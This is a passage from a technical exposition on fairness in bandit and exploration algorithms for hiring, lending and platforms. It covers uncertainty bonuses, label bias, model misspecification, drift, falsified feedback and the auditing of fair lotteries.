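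The last comparison is weak evidence for the UCB scores, because chance could easily explain the gap given standard errors of 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points. The other two methods give clearer evidence of an advantage over the recruiters.

Most of that advantage comes from better prediction, since supervised learning did about as well without a bonus. If the hire rates are accurate, the bonus led to about 114 fewer hires over 2,275 interviews. But when Li and colleagues followed the two algorithms over time, they found no statistically significant difference, and by the end the estimated rates were almost the same. The bonus greatly changed who got an interview and reduced hires modestly or not at all.

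There is less evidence that exploration helped the company learn. Neither algorithm visibly improved over the 16 months. Both could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed, so exploration had little chance to help. In a simulation where the quality of Black applicants rose steadily, the UCB algorithm detected the change much sooner than supervised learning did. When the quality of minority applicants fell instead, the UCB algorithm sharply cut the number it selected. An uncertainty bonus therefore does not permanently favour any group. Li and colleagues also measured quality by the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased.

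### When exploration is a burden

A job applicant benefits when the employer wants to learn about them, but a patient may not benefit from exploration, because it can mean receiving the worse treatment. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) studies services that have no limited places to allocate, so the person served bears the risk.

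In their example, an algorithm directs drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95 percent of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most minority drivers can reach only the bottom one, but one in 20 can use either. The algorithm soon has plenty of data on the top bridge from the majority's trips. A UCB algorithm therefore sends minority drivers who can use either bridge to the bottom one, to collect more data on it. If the top bridge is faster, these drivers lose time because of the majority's presence. If the algorithm had served only the minority, it would have had more data on the bottom bridge and sent them over the top one. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps them.

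The minority's total loss over T trips grows like √T in the bad case and stays below a constant in the good one. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two. The example proves that more data on one group can hurt another, but the harm in it is small. In a million trips, only about 2,500 drivers have a choice, and the bridges differ by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the total loss cannot exceed about 2.5.

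Raghavan and colleagues also show that the problem nearly disappears if people's features vary enough at random. An algorithm that always picks the best-looking option then does almost as well as any other, without experimenting on anyone. Firms in Komiyama and Noda's model fail when they choose this way. The difference is that Raghavan and colleagues use a single formula for everyone, so data on the majority also inform decisions about the minority. A small group that needs its own formula doesn't benefit from the majority's data.

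Efficient exploration can also place the burden on people with poor alternatives. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) considers an untested option open to two groups, each of which also has a known option of its own. Suppose the untested option is worth 0.3, and the known options are worth 0.4 to the first group and 0.8 to the second. A member of the first group then loses 0.1 per test, and a member of the second loses 0.5. An algorithm that minimises total loss will therefore run its tests on the first group, which was already worse off.

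Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, ask more generally what justifies letting a system experiment on people. They apply three principles: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimising their risk) and justice (distributing that risk fairly). They consider this urgent because large populations depend on the transport and healthcare systems involved.

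In hiring, applicants rarely know that an employer is experimenting, and they can't opt out without giving up their chance at the job. This objection applies to a lottery as much as to a UCB algorithm, since both choose people partly to learn about them. But refusing to experiment can also harm people. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that always giving patients the treatment that currently looks best can slow learning and cause other unfairness through lack of information.

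### The complaint of the person passed over

When an uncertainty bonus changes a hiring decision, a particular applicant loses the place. The employer can identify that person, who may well have been the better candidate. Komiyama and Noda's proposed subsidy compensates the firm for its risk but gives nothing to the rejected majority worker.

A defender of the bonus can answer that this worker's lead rests partly on a long record that others never had the chance to build. Someone who wants to compensate for past exclusion would do better to identify the people it harmed, because the bonus goes to whoever is unusual in the data, whether or not anyone has treated them unjustly. The shift towards Asian applicants in the blinded test and the simulation in which Joseph and colleagues found the majority mistreated more often are both examples.

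Joseph and colleagues' rule also prevents the trap that Komiyama and Noda describe, because a group with a poor but short record keeps an equal chance. The employer still gets data on everyone, though more slowly than with a bonus.

Equal chances could work badly for the company in *Hiring as Exploration*. The company's first two years of data contain only about 300 hires, so confidence intervals that must be correct for every applicant at once would probably overlap for nearly everyone. The company would then have to choose interviewees almost at random. Black and Hispanic applicants would get about 13 percent of the interviews, which is more than the recruiters gave them but far less than UCB would. The hire rate would probably be closer to the recruiters' 10 percent than to the algorithms' 27 or 32, because the recruiters' preferences barely predicted whom the company would hire.

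### Three policies on one example

Suppose a lender can make one loan per round and knows from long experience that category A has a merit of 0.60. Borrowers in category B have repaid 55 percent of 20 loans, and B's true merit may be 0.70 or 0.50. The lender uses intervals with a half-width of √(6.45/n) after n loans to B, which keeps the total risk of error over 10,000 rounds at about 5 percent. If we assume for simplicity that B's average soon settles at its true merit, the lender needs about 650 loans to B to tell the categories apart.

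| Over 10,000 rounds | UCB | Highest average | Equal chances until the intervals separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| If B's merit is 0.70: people from B who lose a loan to a worse applicant | 0 | 10,000 | 650 |
| Expected repayments lost | 0 | 1,000 | 65 |
| If B's merit is 0.50: people from A who lose a loan to a worse applicant | 650 | 0 | 650 |
| Expected repayments lost | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Chance that these people had of getting the loan | None | None | 50 percent |

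Both sides of the debate reject choosing by the highest average, which shuts B out for good if B is better.

UCB does at least as well as equal chances on every count of people and repayments. If B is worse, it takes the same 650 loans to establish that under either policy. If B is better, UCB favours B from the start, while the coin toss keeps giving half of the loans to A. The number of people who lose out is therefore not a reason to prefer equal chances.

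As in the earlier comparison with FairBandits, whether this is unfair depends on the chance each candidate had. The difference is greatest if both categories have a merit of 0.60. In that case B's upper bound never falls below 0.60, so UCB gives B all 10,000 loans and A's equally good applicants get none.

The positions differ on whether benefits to other people can justify giving someone a worse chance than an equally or less qualified rival. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes exploration in such settings as sacrificing a particular person's well-being for the possible benefit of future people. Someone who thinks large enough benefits to later applicants can justify this should prefer the bonus here, since it harms no more people than equal chances would and finds good candidates from B sooner. Someone who thinks each applicant has a claim that such benefits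 cannot outweigh should prefer equal chances, even though more people may lose out.

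## Checking the assumptions before use

The fairness guarantee of Joseph and colleagues holds only if the recorded rewards measure merit, the confidence intervals are valid, nobody tampers with the records, and the organisation is able and willing to hold lotteries. A practitioner should check the rewards first, because it may be impossible to tell from the learner's own data that they mismeasure merit.

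### When the reward mismeasures merit

*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* assumes an accurate mapping from people's features to their true quality, and does not claim to correct past injustice or biased data. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) uses the same rule and points out that it lets a learner favour one group if past injustice has lowered the other group's expected reward. This is a limit of the rule itself, and is separate from the problem of a group performing well but having records that understate its performance.

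Suppose a platform assigns jobs to workers, and customers rate each job as good or bad. Workers in category A do 60 percent of their jobs well, and workers in category B do 65 percent well. Customers give about 15 percent of B's good jobs a bad rating, which lowers B's recorded rate to about 55 percent. If δ = 0.05 and the observed averages equal the recorded rates, the lottery in FairBandits ends after about 40,700 jobs.

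| | True merit | Recorded average | Interval when the lottery ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.575 to 0.625 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.525 to 0.575 |

From then on A gets every job, although B is better. The procedure handled its data correctly, but its guarantee covers the ratings, not the quality of the work. A smaller δ would only delay the wrong decision, and more data would narrow B's interval around the wrong value.

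Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on from the measurements available. If the measurements are nearly accurate, an assumption they call "what you see is what you get", then a method that treats similar people similarly is fair. Without that assumption, they argue, nobody can guarantee fairness. Their example is the verbal part of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Researchers have found that its questions function differently for African-American students, so the scores may be inaccurate for that group.

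Something similar happened on a gig-work platform that Jun and colleagues studied for a 2025 paper in *Nature*. Customers rated workers from one to five stars, and lower ratings reduced a worker's share of the revenue from later jobs. The average difference between white and non-white workers' ratings was very small, but the Rotman School of Management reports that non-white workers earned an estimated 91 cents for every dollar earned by white workers. The platform then switched to thumbs up or down. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that the researchers no longer found racial gaps in ratings or income after the switch. Murray reports that 85 percent of customers had already been giving five stars, so this better measure lost little information. A two-point scale would not help in the example above, however, where customers give bad ratings to good work.

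Confidence intervals protect a group on which the learner has few data, but they don't protect a group whose recorded outcomes are biased, because biased data can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the two problems for ordinary classifiers on seven datasets. They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing members caused less discrimination than researchers commonly assume. Biased outcomes did more harm, especially when the features revealed group membership.

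A real platform has no unaltered data to test on. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that label bias, meaning systematic errors in recorded outcomes that differ between groups, mainly affects settings where true outcomes are impossible or expensive to obtain. But a small sample can be enough. The platform could have experts judge 400 of B's jobs without knowing who did them. The share they call good would typically be off by about 2.4 percentage points, so a markdown of 10 points would be easy to detect.

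If the platform knows only that the markdown is at most 0.1, it can raise the upper end of B's interval by 0.1. In the example, the intervals of A and B then overlap however much data the platform collects, so the lottery never ends. The platform loses 0.025 good jobs per round, whether B's true merit is 0.55 or 0.65. Without the adjustment, it loses nothing if B's merit is 0.55 and 0.05 good jobs per round if it is 0.65.

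Another remedy is to stop comparing rewards between groups. A constant markdown for everyone in a group does not change their ranks within it, so the method of Grazzi and colleagues avoids this error. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) directly sets each group's chance of selection, either equal for all groups or in proportion to group size, even if expected rewards differ. Such methods make sense if the groups are equally good, or if the decision-maker wants to treat them as if they were. Friedler and colleagues warn that if the groups really do differ, equalising their outcomes discriminates against the group that performs better.

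### Whose long-term reward counts

The choice of reward matters even more when merit is a Q\* value, because merit then includes other people's reactions to a decision. Jabbari and colleagues describe merit in hiring as long-term benefit to the firm's productivity. If customers are prejudiced against a worker, their reactions can reduce that benefit. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes research at an American restaurant chain that found evidence that customers discriminated by race and gender.

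Suppose two waiters do equally good work and each brings in 0.60 per shift. After a shift by the second waiter, some prejudiced customers stay away, which lowers the next shift's takings by 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, giving the second waiter a shift is worth 0.045 less than giving it to the first. The rule then lets the restaurant give every shift to the first waiter and forbids it to favour the second. If merit were defined as the quality of the work, the rule would require equal chances for both.

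The restaurant's takings are real, so no statistical test will reveal a problem with using them as the reward. The restaurant has to decide beforehand which consequences count toward the reward. It could include correct orders and waiting times, and leave out whether customers return. The definition of Jabbari and colleagues works with any reward between 0 and 1, so a lender could count the benefit to the borrower. But each choice of reward gives a different ranking of people, and the procedure will enforce the ranking that follows from the designer's choice.

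### Noise, model form and drift

Once the reward is right, the intervals have to contain the true merits. FairBandits needs rewards between 0 and 1 and merits that never change. RidgeFair needs merit to be a linear function of the features with fixed weights, and random variation to stay within a known limit.

The limit on random variation is easy to meet when the outcome is repayment or default, but harder when it is an amount of money. If a loan can earn up to $1,000 or lose up to $10,000, the lender has to divide by the full range of $11,000 to use FairBandits. A difference of $100 between two categories then becomes 0.009, and detecting it takes about 800,000 loans to each category. Assuming too little variation would reduce the number of loans needed, but it quickly makes the intervals unreliable. If the real variation is twice what the formula assumes, an interval meant to fail once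 in 100 million cases can fail once in a hundred.

Wider intervals are safer but slower, because doubling the width requires about four times as much data. In the hard case with ten categories, the first category dropped out after 124,000 rounds. With intervals twice as wide, it drops out after about 550,000 rounds. At a thousand loans a day, that takes a year and a half instead of four months.

#### A straight line through a curved relationship

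A linear score can rank applicants in the wrong order no matter how much data the lender has. Suppose one early-career, one mid-career and one late-career applicant compete for a loan in every round, and the lender codes their experience as 0, 0.5 and 1. After an initial lottery, the lender has the same number of cases of each kind and fits a straight line.

| Applicant | True merit | Prediction of the straight line |
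|---|---|---|
| Early career | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Mid-career | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Late career | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Once the intervals are narrow enough, the lender always chooses the late-career applicant, although the mid-career one is better. Lending to more late-career applicants does not correct the mistake. Even if they made up nearly all the data, the line would predict 0.60 for them and 0.48 for mid-career applicants.

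The lender can discover this by comparing predictions with outcomes for each kind of applicant. Mid-career borrowers repay 80 percent of their loans instead of the predicted 53 percent, and 100 loans are enough to see such a difference. The best time to check is before the lottery ends, while the lender is still collecting data on everyone.

The lender could also widen every interval by 0.27, the line's largest error. The three applicants would then stay chained forever, and the lottery would lose 0.27 repayments per round, more than the 0.20 lost by always choosing the late-career applicant. Adding the square of experience as a feature sacrifices much less. It removes the error completely in this example but raises RidgeFair's regret bound by about half, because the model has three weights instead of two.

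#### When merit changes

FairBandits never readmits an arm, so it cannot detect when a dropped arm improves. Suppose categories A and B have merits of 0.70 and 0.60. After about 9,000 rounds, their confidence intervals separate and the algorithm drops B. If B's merit later rises to 0.80, the lender keeps choosing A over more creditworthy applicants from B and loses an average of 0.10 repayments per round.

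Giving every category the same small, permanent chance of being chosen prevents this without breaking the fairness rule. If B keeps a 1 percent chance, the lender makes about 100 loans to B in 10,000 rounds, enough to notice a rise in B's repayment rate from 0.60 to 0.80. While B is still worse, these loans bring only about ten fewer repayments than loans to the better category would.

Old data can still make an interval wrong for some time before anyone notices a change. To keep the exact guarantee, the lender therefore has to limit how far back its data go and widen the intervals by the largest possible change within that period. A shorter period allows less change but also leaves less data. The table shows the best compromise for two categories whose merits may each change by up to 0.1 a year, with the logarithm in FairBandits' margin taken as 20.

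| Loans per day | Best period to use | Half-width of the intervals | Smallest difference the lender can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about two months | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| 10 | about ten months | 0.12 | 0.25 |

If the categories differ by less than this, the lottery never ends. A small lender may therefore be unable to stay exactly fair and still learn anything useful, even if merits change only slowly.

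### Falsified feedback

All this assumes that no one has tampered with the records, but a seller can buy good reviews and a competitor can post bad ones. Zhang and Wang study an attacker who can change rewards by a total of at most C over the whole run. The attacker knows the true merits and sees each choice before deciding how much to change the reward.

A few dozen false records can make FairBandits treat a category unfairly. Suppose categories A and B both have a merit of 0.60, but someone records every repayment from B as a default. After about 160 rounds, A's average is 0.60 and B's is zero, and their confidence intervals no longer overlap. FairBandits then drops B permanently because of 48 false records, and in a run of a million rounds, A gets every remaining loan. Because A is as good as B, the lender's regret is zero and its profits look normal.

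Zhang and Wang prove that their algorithm for smooth merits has the same weakness if two arms are equally good for a sizeable share of contexts. An attacker can make it unfair in a constant share of all rounds with a total change that grows no faster than a power of log T, and the order of the regret bound stays the same. With a similarly small total change, an attacker can instead make both their linear and smooth algorithms choose a clearly worse arm in a constant share of rounds, and regret then grows in proportion to T. A platform that monitors only its losses would notice the second attack but might miss the first.

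Their correction for linear merits has two parts.

1. Extend the initial lottery by a number of rounds proportional to C.
2. When comparing two arms in round t, add a term proportional to C/t to the tolerance.

The second part works because a fixed total of false rewards has less effect as uncorrupted data accumulate. In FairBandits, we could similarly widen each interval by C/n after n observations. With C = 48, separating two categories with a difference of 0.2 would take about 3,700 rounds instead of 1,900.

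The corrected linear algorithm is fair with probability at least 1 − 1/T, and its regret is of order log² T + C. Zhang and Wang prove that no fair algorithm can do better. Protection adds more regret when merits are smooth and there are many features. With ten features, a smoothness of 2, a million rounds and C = 200, it adds about 58,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the regret for the same problem without an attack is about 19,000. The platform must also know C in advance, and Zhang and Wang leave the case of an unknown C for future work.

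The correction was tested in simulations with 10,000 rounds and C = 200, in which the attacker made half of the arms look worse than they were. It was also tested on the wine data, where the attacker set the recorded profits of the economy and premium agents to zero until the budget ran out. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Algorithm | Regret, simulation | Unfair rounds, simulation | Regret, wine | Unfair rounds, wine |
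|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: fair, with correction | 2,771 | 446 | 1,775 | 251 |
| Linear: fair, without correction | 7,069 | 4,752 | 2,737 | 3,409 |
| Linear: UCB | 3,525 | 3,902 | 2,770 | 3,640 |
| Linear: lottery only | 22,860 | 0 | 2,147 | 0 |
| Smooth: fair, with correction | 1,383 | 148 | 1,620 | 239 |
| Smooth: fair, without correction | 1,933 | 3,043 | 2,606 | 2,895 |
| Smooth: Hu and colleagues, simplified | 1,635 | 2,995 | 1,979 | 2,156 |
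| Smooth: lottery only | 4,162 | 0 | 2,151 | 0 |

Without the correction, the fair algorithms made about as many unfair decisions as the ordinary ones, and sometimes more. On the wine data, they also earned less than a permanent lottery. The correction reduced unfair rounds by more than 90 percent in every test. Most of the regret it adds comes from the longer initial lottery. In the linear simulation, this lottery lasted 985 rounds and accounted for roughly 2,250 of the total regret of 2,771.

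The corrected algorithms still made hundreds of unfair decisions because Zhang and Wang again replaced the constants from the proof with much smaller ones. The attacks in these experiments also raised regret sharply, so the experiments do not test the covert attack, which is supported only by the proof.

### Lotteries, delays and short-sighted lenders

An organisation also needs to be free to decide by lot. Kannan and colleagues mention that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. A lender that refuses someone by lot can cite only the draw and its own uncertainty, and it should find out beforehand whether the law accepts those reasons. A lender with no limit on the number of loans can avoid the problem by accepting everyone in a chain, as RidgeFair does.

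Feedback has to arrive soon enough to be useful. In the earlier example with four categories, the lottery ended after 3,365 rounds and lost about 770 repayments. A lender making a thousand loans a day would finish those rounds in less than four days. But if it takes a year to find out whether a borrower repays, the lottery among all four categories continues for another 365,000 loans and loses about 114,000 repayments. No learner would have repayment data during that year, but a lender without the fairness rule could follow an informed guess. Using an early sign such as a missed first payment shortens the wait, but the lender then has to check whether that sign measures merit equally well in every group.

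Finally, whoever makes the decisions must accept the losses from experimenting. Kannan and colleagues study platforms such as Prosper, where individuals lend to each other, and Airbnb, where hosts choose their guests. These people use the platform only occasionally. Like the firms in Komiyama and Noda's model, they choose whoever has the best record so far instead of experimenting. The platform can't order them to experiment, but it can pay them to do so.

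Suppose category A has an average of 0.60 and B has an average of 0.55, and their intervals overlap. The platform tosses a coin to choose between them. If the result is B, it offers the lender slightly more than 0.05 to choose B, which costs about 0.025 per loan on average. When the platform sees everything the lenders see, it can keep every round fair with high probability by paying a total of order √(k³T), the same order as FairBandits' regret. For three categories and a million rounds, this is about 5,200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

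A regulator who sees only which categories receive loans is much worse off. With three or more categories, keeping every round fair costs at least one full repayment per round.

1. At the start, the regulator knows nothing about the lenders' records, so it must give every category an equal chance whatever those records contain.
2. Averages can differ by as much as 1, so the payment for the category drawn by lot must be at least 1.
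3. Lenders always accept such a payment, whatever they know about the categories. Their choices therefore reveal nothing about the records.
4. The regulator knows no more in the next round than before, so it must pay the same amount again, and the lottery never ends.

If the regulator tolerates a limited number of unfair rounds, of order k² ln(k/δ), the payments fall back to about √(k³T). The regulator can then offer smaller payments and learn from the lenders' refusals. With two categories, it can keep every round fair with total payments of order √T. But when applicants differ in their features, either the payments or the number of unfair rounds must grow in proportion to T. So a regulator usually needs access to the lenders' records to pay for fair lending at a reasonable price.

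### Auditing a running system

Kannan and colleagues explain the fairness rule by imagining an auditor who knows everyone's merit and reviews each decision afterward. A real auditor does not know the merits, so they have to combine several partial checks.

The system should record the following for every round, including the applicants it rejected:

- each applicant's features and confidence interval;
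- each applicant's chance of being chosen, and the result of the draw;
- the outcome for the person chosen, and the date on which it became known.

The record needs to include each applicant's chance of being selected, because the rule applies to those chances and a list of successful applicants doesn't reveal them. With this record, an auditor can look for rounds in which two applicants had different chances although their intervals were chained. Each such round is either a software error or a deliberate departure from the procedure. The auditor can also check whether the draws matched the recorded chances. Someone with a one-in-four chance in each of 1,000 rounds should win about 250 times, with a standard deviation of about 14, so 320 wins would need an explanation.

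The next check is whether the intervals are reliable. Among 1,000 borrowers with a predicted merit of 0.60, between about 570 and 630 should repay. The auditor should repeat this comparison for each group, type of applicant and period, because a linear model can be right on average but wrong for mid-career applicants, for example. The comparison requires recent data on everyone, which is another reason to give every category of applicant a small minimum chance of selection.

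An auditor can test the whole system by simulation. The auditor takes real applicants' features, invents a formula for their merits, generates outcomes from it and runs the actual software. Because the merits are known, the auditor can count unfair rounds. If 59 simulated runs contain no unfair round, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of runs under the same conditions would contain one. Checking a guarantee that at most one run in 10,000 contains an unfair round would take about 30,000 runs.

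The auditor should then break the assumptions on purpose, for example by marking down one group's outcomes by 0.1, making a merit drift or falsifying 50 records. The software must make its decisions using the altered outcomes, while the auditor judges those decisions by the true merits. This shows how large an error can get before the system starts to treat people unfairly.

An auditor can also use later data to review real decisions. Suppose that after two years the interval for category A runs from 0.58 to 0.62 and the one for B from 0.68 to 0.72. If merits have been stable, every early round in which A had the better chance of being chosen was unfair. This review finds only violations between categories whose intervals have separated, so it would miss a case in which false records led to the exclusion of an equally good category. The recorded intervals would not reveal the error either,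 because they did separate. To find it, the auditor has to compare the records with an independent source, such as bank statements.

The auditor should also count mistreatments, which are cases where someone is passed over in a round while a person of lower merit is chosen. FairBandits can cause more mistreatments than UCB1 without breaking the rule because it uses a lottery, so an audit should report how many people were mistreated in each group and their chances of being chosen.
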